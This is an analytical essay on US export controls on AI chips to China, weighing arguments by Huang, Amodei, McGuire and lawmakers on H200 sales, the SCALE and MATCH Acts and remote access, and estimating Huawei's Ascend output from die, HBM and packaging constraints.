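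Sellers usually defend exports of the H200 by saying it is an old chip, well behind what American companies use. The best answer is in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank (Hopper is the Nvidia generation that includes the H100 and H200). A buyer can make up for a weaker chip by buying more of them, so the paper compares performance per dollar. On 8-bit arithmetic, which the institute thought most training still used, an H200 gives about 70% of the performance per dollar of the newer B300. Matching a B300 cluster therefore takes about 43% more spending on chips, and the institute estimated that a whole training cluster would cost around 50% more. The Chinese government could subsidise a good part of that extra cost.

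The institute estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales would cut that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. This range is wide because the ratio depends on how many chips Chinese companies want and on whether American companies can use the B300's much faster 4-bit arithmetic, which the H200 lacks. The institute also pointed out that H200s for China need memory and packaging capacity that could go into newer chips for American buyers. The H200 rule later required exporters to certify that their sales would not divert this capacity.

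Actual sales never came near these scenarios. The rule capped shipments at half of American volume, few chips had arrived by July, and in November Nvidia stopped shipping. McGuire had also called Beijing's refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get a better chip. Yet within days of Trump's announcement, Sacks was complaining that China was rejecting the better H200 too. American conditions probably explain some of the delay, but McGuire and the institute seem to have overestimated how freely China would buy. If China buys little, sales will add less to its computing power than they feared and hurt Huawei less than Huang hopes.

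### Where they would draw the line

Amodei wants the broadest restrictions. In January 2025, when Nvidia could still sell the H20 to China freely, he wanted to ban it too. In a September 2026 essay, he asked Washington to deny China powerful accelerators and the machines for making them, and to act against smuggling and remote access, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). He wants democracies to share chips and chipmaking machines with one another and deny them to adversaries, and he has called the Match Act and the AI Overwatch Act a good first step.

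McGuire argues for keeping the performance limits that applied before December 2025, which the H200 exceeds about ninefold. Officials can check whether a chip complies by reading its specification sheet, but the limits don't restrict how many chips below them can be sold. A million H20s do about as much arithmetic as 160,000 H200s. The Institute for Progress therefore considers total computing power as well as the quality of each chip, and the Carnegie Endowment thinks the most important question is whether China gets a few hundred thousand H200-class chips or several million. On that view, a small, capped sale is tolerable, but Amodei would disagree.

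John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the remote access rule in November, saying that America's most advanced AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). His statement leaves open what to do about older chips. He has also pressed Congress to pass bipartisan export control legislation (House Select Committee on the CCP's *ICYMI* (2026)).

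Moolenaar has also asked the Commerce Department to enforce a rule from early 2025 that makes chip factories treat advanced designs as controlled AI processors unless an exemption applies. His reason, given in a letter reported in Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, was that Huawei had obtained millions of Ascend dies from TSMC in 2023 and 2024 through a front company, Sophgo. If he is right, Huawei grew in those years mainly by getting around the manufacturing controls, while Nvidia was still selling weakened chips in China.

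Warren said in December 2025 that selling the H200 risked "turbocharging China's bid for technological and military dominance", a claim that ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) quotes and disputes. The AI Overwatch Act, which she introduced in the Senate with the Republican Jim Banks, is milder. It now includes a Blackwell ban, but H200 sales could continue if Congress did not object. Her distrust of the Commerce Department helps explain why she wants Congress to have that power. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren and Senator Chris Coons wrote that the department had reportedly handed its investigation of Megaspeed to the Justice Department, and that the inquiry changed after Nvidia contacted Commerce officials.

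### Answers to the Huawei argument, and the sellers' replies

Huang argues that a ban gives Huawei a protected home market. The Institute for Progress replies that Beijing already protects that market. Chinese regulators have blocked the H20 and another weakened Nvidia chip, the RTX 6000D, and the government can keep creating demand for domestic chips through rules on what state bodies buy. ITIF, a Washington think tank that supports the sales but opposes the 25% fee, reasonably responds that the sales move money from Chinese chipmakers to American ones, even if only some customers can buy. AsiaOne reported that by May 2026 Washington had cleared about ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy the H200.

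Huang next argues that customers' money makes Huawei better. The opponents have the stronger case on this point for now. Anthropic points out that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls began, and its chipmakers still trail. Huawei also cannot use its revenue to buy extreme ultraviolet machines, because ASML is not allowed to sell them to it. The sellers can reply that customers, unlike subsidies, provide fault reports and repeat orders. They can also say that the shortage of machines and memory may not last. McGuire's production forecast stops at 2027. If Chinese toolmakers and CXMT catch up after that, the customers Huawei won in the meantime will start to matter.

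Opponents of selling the chips say least about developers. Amodei does not claim that Chinese programmers will keep using CUDA under a ban. He considers the question secondary because he thinks AI is closer to nuclear weapons than to telecommunications, so who has the strongest systems matters more than whose software programmers use. Anthropic adds that an executive at a Chinese cloud company called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's progress toward self-sufficiency. If he is right, selling chips would not keep China dependent either.

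Supporters of sales reply that developers who leave CUDA will not return, because they would have to pay to switch a second time. Washington can stop chip sales at any time, but it cannot order programmers back to CUDA. The opponents' only good answer is that delivered chips are also hard to take back, and they work for years.

McGuire argues, contrary to Huang, that selling American chips to China would help Chinese companies expand abroad. He says Chinese chips stay in China because China is short of them, and in December 2025 he could find no large AI data centre abroad that a Chinese company owned and ran. In his view, millions of H200s would relieve the shortage and free Ascend chips for subsidised data centres in developing countries. One of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 depends on the same mechanism. By Huang's account, however, Huawei was already exporting in May 2026, while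 Nvidia was shut out of China. A government that wants a foothold abroad can export some chips even while its own companies are short of them.

Huang's last claim is that selling chips to China brings influence. Anthropic thinks a large American lead in AI would bring more influence, including in talks with Beijing about AI safety. It believes that stopping smuggling, remote access and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Supporters of selling have two serious replies.

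One objection is that chips get around the controls, and Anthropic supplies much of the evidence. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. DeepSeek reportedly trained its latest model on banned chips, and Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained theirs in Southeast Asian data centres. American companies then lose legal sales while the best Chinese labs get chips anyway. Amodei's answer in 2025 was that a billion dollars of trade can be hidden but ten billion hardly can, and that China needs millions of chips. The cases since then fall between those two sums. Megaspeed has bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's chips since June 2024, according to Warren and Coons, though how many of them reached China is still under investigation. The remote access rule should close the Southeast Asian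 route if officials enforce it.

The other reply is that refusing to sell chips gives the United States only a temporary lead, because China will eventually make good chips itself. Amodei partly concedes this. In January 2025 he wrote that if China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful AI, "at least temporarily", and that it was unclear whether this would last. He hopes AI will help build better AI, so that a short lead grows into a long one. If that happens, a lead over the next few years would justify losing almost any number of customers. Otherwise, the United States will have given up the Chinese market for a temporary lead.

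Amodei's timeline has also moved. In early 2025 he expected AI smarter than almost all humans to arrive in 2026 or 2027. By September 2026 he was writing of a lead over "the next 3-5 years", which he called the window when AI matters most geopolitically, according to People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). A longer window gives Huawei more time to grow, which makes Huang's worry harder to dismiss.

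### What the opponents stand to gain

Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, whose models are often cheaper and free to download. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that Amodei wants restrictions to protect his company's advantage. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, makes a similar charge from the American right. Anthropic also needs large numbers of AI chips, so it gains if fewer go to Chinese buyers.

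Amodei denies a protectionist motive, and two facts give his denial some support. In his July statement he opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese open models, a ban that would have helped Anthropic more directly than chip controls do. He also attacked Nvidia's H200 sales although Nvidia is a major investor in Anthropic, as Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) pointed out.

ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a newsletter commentary on the May paper, argues that Anthropic is more confident in its beliefs about China than its evidence supports. The evidence on Huawei's output, at least, is narrower than it looks, because Anthropic's figures of 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027 are the same as McGuire's, so the two do not confirm each other.

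The lawmakers have political interests. Moolenaar leads a committee devoted to rivalry with the Chinese Communist Party, and Warren's party gains from a scandal that involves Trump's Commerce Department.

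## Positions between the two, and the view from Beijing

Huang and Amodei argue about whether to sell AI chips to China, but Washington could also sell some chips and refuse others, sell chips but withhold the machines that make them, or keep the chips outside China and let Chinese companies rent them. Lawmakers and researchers have argued for each of these policies. Beijing worries instead that Chinese AI relies on chips another government can cut off.

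### Selling only what Huawei can match

A government that wants to sell only some chips could set the limit by how far they lag the American frontier. Lutnick did this when he spoke of Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and the administration later planned to sell chips "about 18 months behind the state of the art", according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. Such a limit rises as Nvidia's chips improve, regardless of Huawei's progress. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* gives a projection that the chip Nvidia makes in the third quarter of 2027 will have 26 times the performance of the one Huawei releases that year. If the gap is that wide, a chip 18 months behind Nvidia's best could still be far better than any Chinese one.

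The alternative is to set the limit relative to the best Chinese chip. Moolenaar proposed this in an August 2025 letter to Lutnick, published by the House Select Committee on China (2025), which he chairs. He wanted to sell only chips that were at most marginally better than what China could make at commercial scale. He wrote that selling chips keeps Chinese companies reliant on American hardware, but that selling chips even moderately better than China's own would undermine American AI developers and cloud companies.

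In April 2026 he turned the proposal into a U.S. House bill, the *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act. One of its stated aims is to hold back Chinese chipmakers by "crowding out their domestic markets with United States AI hardware". This is the Huawei argument, though the bill's sponsor is one of the lawmakers who most want to restrict Nvidia. The bill applies to China and several other countries, including Russia and Iran, and would work as follows.

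1. The Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence publish measures of Chinese AI hardware, including arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and the speed of the links between chips. Each year they estimate what China makes, imports and rents.
2. They find the best chip that a Chinese company designs, that a factory in China makes, and that comes in large enough numbers to meet at least 25% of yearly demand.
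3. The department sets the limit at no more than 110% of that chip's performance and refuses licences for anything faster, including for remote access.
4. If no Chinese chip passes the 25% test, the department refuses every application.
5. Even below the limit, the department presumes a refusal if a sale would lift the computing power China and the other listed countries own or can rent above 5% of the American total.

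An Ascend 950 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 8,000. If it were the reference chip, the limit would be 8,800, far below the H200's TPP of about 16,000. The H200's TPP is also about 32% higher than the 910C's, according to AI Frontiers, and 910Cs with dies from TSMC would not count, because TSMC made those dies in Taiwan.

The limit rises as Huawei improves. ChinaTalk doesn't expect a Chinese chip to match the H100 until late 2027. Once Huawei made enough of such a chip, the next yearly review could raise the limit to 17,600. The H200's computing speed would then fall within the limit, though its memory might still be too fast. After that, the department could lower the limit only by telling Congress in writing about a specific security threat.

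The attraction is that each sale could take an order from Huawei without giving China a better chip than it can make, because American companies would sell only the kind of chip a Chinese buyer could already get at home. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026) says American companies could go on competing "where it is safe to do so". Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* recommends a looser middle course, selling China highly capable chips, though not the best, so that Chinese companies have less to gain by speeding up development of their own.

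Moolenaar's version would allow sales too late. Until a Chinese chip can meet a quarter of demand, Washington would allow no sales, and Huawei would have the market to itself in the years when Huang thinks customers help it most. Once Huawei can meet a quarter of demand, its customers will have a Chinese chip almost as good as the American one, and little reason to switch to a supplier that Washington may cut off.

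The 5% cap might block sales even then. The Institute for Progress projected that Chinese companies would be able to rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad at the end of 2026, and Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that chips rented abroad supply roughly 30% of their computing power. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over* reports both figures. Together they imply a Chinese total of about 3.3 million, which is 5% of about 67 million. American companies were deploying around 14 million AI chips in 2025, by the count in Moolenaar's August letter, so the American total may well be below 67 million, in which case China is already over the cap.

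Officials would also have to agree on what counts as matching. When the administration approved the H200, it treated Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 as a match for Nvidia's NVL72. In a letter of 12 December 2025, Moolenaar replied that the Huawei system kept up only by using far more chips and that a country's total computing power was the "single most decisive factor" (House Select Committee on China, 2025). The H200 would be allowed if officials compared whole systems, but not if they compared single chips.

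Production estimates are just as uncertain. Moolenaar's August letter cited a Commerce Department projection of at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, and by December officials reportedly expected "a few million" of the 910C in 2026. A rule with a 25% test depends on estimates like these and can be no more reliable than they are.

Another proposal is to sort chips by use rather than speed. Leicht, in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, points out that China's plan to spread AI through its economy needs few chips for training leading models but a lot of capacity for inference (running finished models). He argues that China already could not count on importing training chips or Western chipmaking machines, but had reason to believe that Washington would not seriously hinder its use of AI. Selling the H20, which suits inference, would preserve that belief. However, the Chinese army also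 runs finished models, so sorting chips this way does nothing to prevent the military uses that worry Anthropic.

### Selling chips but not the machines that make them

The Trump administration has already practised a version of this policy. It licensed the H200 and left in place the controls on chipmaking equipment, which Washington has not substantially updated since December 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

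As long as Huawei has more orders than it can fill, it can charge high prices and spend the profits on Chinese toolmakers. If Nvidia filled the remaining orders, demand for Huawei's chips would be lower, and Huawei would have less money and less reason to expand. Beijing might pay for the expansion anyway, but equipment controls would still keep Huawei's suppliers from buying the best machines, which would limit how many chips Huawei could make.

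A good argument for caring more about chipmaking machines than chips is that the machines determine what China can make for years to come. Chips overheat, wear out or become obsolete within a few years, as *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out. CNAS wants to restrict both. On this reasoning, a lithography machine gives China a more lasting gain than an H200 does. The temporary gain from an H200 is still real, though, and anyone who thinks the next few years will decide the contest over AI will find it too large.

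Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI plan, told a House subcommittee that chipmaking machines were "perhaps even more important" than the chips. In *Export Control Loopholes*, Ball (2025) says Chinese factories use ASML's immersion lithography machines to make every Huawei AI chip and every unit of Chinese HBM. These machines are a generation older than the extreme ultraviolet ones, and the Dutch government still lets ASML sell some of them to certain Chinese companies to make ordinary chips. Chinese buyers then stockpile them or move them to advanced production lines. American law also largely bars Applied Materials and Lam Research from selling tools that their Japanese competitor Tokyo Electron may sell. Ball set aside the dispute over chip sales, but he acknowledged that Nvidia and AMD could lose their hold on developers because of chip controls.

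Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, also supports controls on chipmaking equipment. When Senator Pete Ricketts asked him at a Senate hearing on 2 June 2026 whether they were critical to the American advantage over China, Rubio said they were, and added that the American lead in AI was "not irreversible" and had to be sustained (Ramirez Uribe, 2026, *Rubio says AI advancements could 'destabilize societies all over the world'*). ABC News counts him among the supporters of tighter export controls. His answer concerned equipment, though, and the administration was by then licensing H200 sales.

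Ricketts is a sponsor of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, which would tighten those controls. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 2 April 2026. The bill aims to write the existing equipment controls into law, so that no administration can relax them on its own, and to bring Dutch and Japanese rules up to the American standard.

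The bill would ban sales of immersion lithography machines to any buyer in China. Lawmakers have since removed a similar ban on cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep, narrow holes in silicon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Five Chinese companies (Huawei, SMIC, CXMT, Hua Hong and YMTC) would also lose access to spare parts and servicing for machines they already own. Allied governments would have 150 days, extendable once by up to 90 days, to adopt equivalent rules. After that, Washington would apply its own rules to their companies' exports, on the grounds that the machines contain or depend on American technology.

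The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, and the Senate's amendment to the defence bill contains a stronger version, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime*. The House bill, as Baumgartner introduced it, would expire after five years.

The ban on servicing could have the greatest effect. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep engineers at Chinese factories full time to calibrate machines and swap parts, and that some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without them. ChinaTalk doubts this, because most of those engineers are Chinese and could keep doing the same work for the factories at higher pay. Parts would be harder to replace, because the lasers in ASML's machines wear out and come from only a few suppliers, such as ASML's subsidiary Cymer and Japan's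 Gigaphoton. A Chinese company, RSLaser, might replace some of them. A ban could also push Chinese factories to buy more Chinese tools, especially for etching and deposition, where domestic equipment is already close to what advanced chips require.

The main obstacle to combining chip sales with a ban on chipmaking machines is that the allies would lose export income. Chipmaking equipment is the largest Dutch export to China and the second-largest Japanese one, according to McGuire's endorsement in the Office of Rep. Michael Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026). Washington would be asking ASML and Tokyo Electron to give up that income while Nvidia goes on selling accelerators to the same country. CNAS calls this "a hard ask" and thinks the United States needs to show it will tighten chip controls too. Washington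 could use the threat in the MATCH Act to force the allies to comply, but CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that the bill's breadth raises serious questions for relations with Europe. The more chips America sells, the harder it is to persuade the allies to withhold the machines.

### Renting computing power instead of shipping chips

One objection to selling AI chips to China is that an H200 delivered to Shenzhen will work for years, whatever Washington decides later. If a Chinese company instead rents the chip in a data centre abroad, the owner can end the contract, or a government can order it to. The customer still writes programs for CUDA, and the American supplier still earns money.

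Moolenaar also made this case in his August 2025 letter. He wanted the same performance limit for cloud access as for sales, because Chinese customers could otherwise rent chips that they could not buy. Below that limit, he favoured renting. "Controlled remote access", he wrote, would still lock Chinese customers into American technology, while cloud companies could check who their customers were, log each job, and turn away the Chinese military and anyone trying to train a leading model. Nvidia would also gain, because cloud companies would buy more chips.

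But a customer who trains a model on rented chips can copy the model's weights home and keep them after the contract ends. The provider has to catch the training run while it is under way, which means watching its customers' work closely. A data centre company in Malaysia has less reason to do that than Microsoft or Amazon under American supervision. To address part of the problem, the SCALE Act would bar a cloud company that buys American chips under a licence from passing model weights trained on them to anyone not named in the application.

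By June 2026 Moolenaar had become much warier of cloud access. He and the Democrat Josh Gottheimer sponsored a bill against Chinese access to advanced chips through cloud platforms, and he said that China "will buy what it can and steal the rest" (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole*, 2026). Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress expected the computing power that Chinese companies could rent abroad to nearly triple during 2027, to 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

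The rule of 16 November largely closed off that growth. Suppliers now need an American licence to serve any large Chinese customer. Within days, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said his company might need longer to develop a future generation of its Hunyuan model and that the change "sets everyone back in China". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said it might scale back its long-term target for building data centres. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance, and at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in South-East Asia, The Straits Times reported.

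Washington has thus shown that it can quickly withdraw rented access. But Chinese companies now know this too, and a customer who expects to lose access will treat a rented chip as a stopgap while looking for a Chinese one. The Commerce Department could still carry out Moolenaar's original idea through licences by approving only customers who accept logging.

### The view from Beijing

Chinese officials present the American controls as an attack on trade. On 13 November Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said of the chip proposals in Congress that abusing export controls served no one's interests. On 17 November the Ministry of Commerce said it firmly opposed the remote access rule, which it said interfered with normal business between Chinese and foreign companies, according to the Global Times. *Washington uses Nvidia's Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions* (Global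 Times, 2026) reported that Mao repeated on 3 December that China's position had not changed.

None of these statements includes an admission that the controls might help China. Beijing's conduct fits that idea better, since it has urged companies to use Chinese chips and held back H200s that American officials had cleared. Its distrust of American supply hardened in April 2018, when Washington cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company. Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS, a former Pentagon official, says Chinese leaders treated that as a turning point and a justification for self-reliance. He told senators in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Allen, 2025) that no American policy would now persuade China to give up replacing American technology. In an example he admitted was extreme, he suggested that if Washington offered to sell China nuclear submarines, Beijing would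 buy and copy them but keep paying its own shipyards, because it would never trust the sales to last.

A scholar who advises the Chinese government on AI policy told The Straits Times anonymously that Chinese chips and computing systems still lagged behind American ones, but that he preferred to see the curbs as "giving us a window period to grow ourselves". While American chips are scarce, Chinese companies have to buy domestic ones, so domestic chipmakers get orders they might otherwise lose to Nvidia.

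Analysts in the state press say much the same. Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute thinks further curbs could speed up Chinese innovation and hurt American companies, and that Washington is going to great lengths "merely to buy itself some time". Chen says Ascend and Cambricon processors can already handle many inference tasks. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, expects a long halt in H200 shipments to speed up the move to domestic chips, which are catching up with the H200.

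These analysts have a motive to predict that the controls will backfire, since Americans who believe them may drop the controls. Their admissions therefore carry more weight. Chen acknowledges that tighter controls may delay China's access to some high-end chips. Xiang Ligang, another industry analyst, said the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time", and named the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck. Amodei and McGuire could cite these admissions, although Huang could cite the same analysts' more optimistic claims.

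The window is useful only if Chinese factories can fill the new orders. SMIC is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek are waiting more than a year for the latest chips, according to Benjamin Ho of the investment bank Maybank. Guo Shan, a partner at Hutong Research, thinks the MATCH Act could limit production further.

Chinese AI companies have mostly sounded less hopeful than the government's adviser. In July 2024 Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, said money had never been the problem, but "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Allen told the senators that in May 2025 a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business had called the shortage of processors the business's most severe difficulty. DeepSeek later tried to train a model on Huawei chips at the authorities' urging but failed because of persistent technical faults, according to Moolenaar's August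 2025 letter, which cited the Financial Times. Nvidia still had 55% of the Chinese market for AI chips in 2025, by Wang's figure, although Beijing had been pressing companies to buy Chinese chips.

Price is another reason to prefer Nvidia. Wang says a CloudMatrix 384 costs about $8 million, more than smaller developers can afford. Ho expects Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu to cope best with the shortage, because they invested early in data centres and hardware inside China. Start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax make no chips and own few, and he thinks they will have to rent capacity from their larger rivals.

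## How many AI chips Huawei and other Chinese firms can make

Whether more customers or more money could speed up production of Chinese AI chips depends on what is in shortest supply. Each chip needs processor dies, memory and packaging, so extra dies can't make up for a shortage of memory or packaging capacity.

Huawei's Ascend 910C, for example, contains two dies and eight stacks of HBM. A company with 2 million dies and 4 million stacks has enough dies for a million chips but enough memory for only 500,000. If one package in five fails, it ships 400,000 chips and has a million dies left over. Since 2025, Huawei has probably been short of memory and comparatively well supplied with dies.

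### Processor dies from TSMC and SMIC

Many of the dies in Huawei's recent accelerators came from TSMC. In 2024 Huawei bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through the front company Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a 2025 analysis by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the number of Ascend dies from TSMC at more than 2.9 million. The older Ascend 910B uses one die and the 910C uses two, so that stock would be enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to use it up within nine months.

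SMIC makes the Ascend 950's smaller dies on its newest process, N+3. It is unclear how many it can make, because estimates of its advanced capacity differ by more than a factor of two. Patel and colleagues gave what they called a conservative estimate of 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres or better by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. In February 2026, Nikkei put China's current output of relatively advanced chips at under 20,000 wafers, according to ARY News' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026). The two figures may cover different processes, and a factory's output can be lower than its capacity.

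On either figure, advanced chips are a small part of SMIC's business. The Global Times reported that SMIC could process about 1.12 million wafers a month at the end of September 2026, counted as 8-inch wafers. That equals about 500,000 of the 12-inch wafers used to make advanced chips.

Huawei's accelerators do not need many wafers. About 140 dies the size of the Ascend 950's fit on a 12-inch wafer, and with one defect for every five square centimetres, about 45% of them, or 64, would work. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, which takes 2.1 million working dies, or 2.7 million if a fifth of the packages fail. To make 2.7 million at a 45% yield, SMIC would have to process about 3,500 wafers a month. SMIC publishes no yields for this process, and the true yield could be much lower, but even at 20% it would need only about 8,000 wafers a month.

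Huawei's phones need more wafers than its accelerators do. Huawei sells tens of millions of phones, and SMIC makes their processors too. If Huawei wants 40 million phone processors a year, each 137 square millimetres, and 70% of them work (the yield Epoch AI uses as an example for a chip of that size), they would take about 10,000 wafers a month. If Nikkei's figure is right, Huawei's phones and accelerators together could use most of the country's advanced output and leave little for anyone else. That would fit the view in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) that SMIC's limited capacity is a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design skill.

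Patel and colleagues disagreed. They thought SMIC would have enough capacity for Ascend dies by the end of 2025, and that Huawei could make fewer phone processors if it had to, because other Chinese phone makers, such as Oppo and Xiaomi, can still buy theirs from TSMC. By their capacity figures, memory was the only serious limit, and they estimated that with enough of it Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026.

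SMIC's published accounts do not show whether its lines for AI accelerators are full. It used 93.7% of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026), and its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said it could not fully meet demand. But he said the surge in demand came mostly from other parts for AI data centres, such as power-management chips and components for optical links. SMIC makes most of those on older lines than the ones it uses for accelerators.

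China also aims to expand its capacity to 100,000 advanced wafers a month within one to two years and much more by 2030. SMIC, Hua Hong (China's second-largest foundry) and several companies linked to Huawei are expanding or preparing to start production, according to ARY News. Huawei is adding two plants of its own, which could eventually outproduce SMIC's comparable lines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, the fourth most of any company. If even half of the planned capacity is ready on time, dies will not limit Huawei's output for several years.

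### The memory shortage

HBM is scarcer, and the sources agree more about this than about SMIC. Huawei's recent accelerators relied mainly on stockpiled Korean memory. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in the few weeks between December 2024, when the US announced its HBM controls, and the deadline for full compliance. They put the total stockpile at 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

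Epoch AI estimates how much high-bandwidth memory Huawei had left at the start of 2026. It assumes that 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. Those chips contain 6.1 million stacks, but Huawei would have used 7.6 million if a fifth of the packages failed. The remaining 2.8 million stacks would be enough for 350,000 more 910Cs, of which 280,000 would work at the same failure rate.

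Epoch AI adds 150,000 910Cs to these because Huawei also used smuggled HBM in 2025, which spared part of the stockpile. It estimates the amount of smuggled HBM indirectly, from the revenue of CoAsia and Faraday, two distributors of Samsung memory that have allegedly sent HBM to China. It counts their revenue above the usual level as sales of smuggled HBM, at an assumed price of $15 a gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. Patel and colleagues thought that this route had closed by September 2025, after they exposed it, but that there could be others.

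Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei will depend on what it can smuggle and on CXMT. CXMT has three plants for ordinary memory that can each process about 100,000 wafers a month, and plants under construction or discussion could raise its total past 600,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). HBM is much harder to make because a fault in any layer can ruin the whole stack. With eight layers, a 96% success rate per layer yields about 72% working stacks, and an 85% rate yields about 27%.

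CXMT is near the lower of those results. Only about 20% to 30% of its stacks of HBM3E, the generation before the newest, are usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, people familiar with the matter told Reuters, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. In tests, they performed closer to SK Hynix's older HBM3. CXMT does not seem to have mastered HBM3 either. DonanımHaber's *Çin'in HBM rakibi çuvalladı*, a second-hand Turkish report, gives yields of 25% to 30% and attributes them partly to the thousands of tiny vertical connections that run through each stack.

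CXMT planned to begin limited production of HBM3E by the end of 2026. In November, Tom's Hardware reported that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. A CXMT packaging plant in Shanghai, worth at least $2.5 billion, was due to be ready by the end of the year. XMC, a smaller company in Wuhan, had been building an HBM line since early 2024, but nobody had confirmed that it was producing any.

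Converting more lines to HBM would also cost CXMT money. Ordinary memory is in short supply worldwide, and CXMT's gross margin on its main business was almost 85% in the first half of 2026. CXMT cannot sell a wafer as ordinary memory at that margin if it uses the wafer for HBM, where most of the stacks fail. Beijing wants domestic accelerators and can push the company to accept the loss, but more orders for Huawei would not by themselves make HBM more profitable than ordinary memory.

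Huawei gets around the HBM shortage by using slower memory in the Ascend 950PR. Epoch AI infers from the chip's bandwidth, and from a picture that appears to show it, that the memory is something like LPDDR, the cheaper and slower type found in phones and laptops, which CXMT makes in large quantities. Huawei describes the memory as its own type of HBM but does not name the maker, and Tom's Hardware lists a card built on the 950PR as carrying 112 gigabytes of HBM. If Epoch AI is wrong, someone is making far more HBM for Huawei than anybody has found. That is possible, though the low bandwidth makes it less likely.

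### Packaging

China has a relatively strong packaging industry. Companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades. Huawei still loses chips during packaging, and Epoch AI assumes that 20% of packages fail. According to MEXC News' *Huawei's aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia's market dominance*, people familiar with Huawei's plans told Bloomberg in 2025 that the shortage of accelerators was partly due to the difficulty of combining two dies in the 910C.

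Packaging will matter more in later generations. Huawei plans to double performance with the Ascend 960 and again with the 970, but Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to be only about 20% denser. Most of the gain must therefore come from putting more silicon in each package, through larger dies or more of them, so each chip will need more of SMIC's output. Epoch AI assumes in its forecasts to 2028 that memory remains the limit, and says the forecasts are upper bounds if dies or packaging run short first.

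### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips each source of memory could support in 2026 and adds them up. Its median estimate of the total is 1.5 million, which matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expected to ship.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100-equivalents (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower Chinese memory | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
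| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

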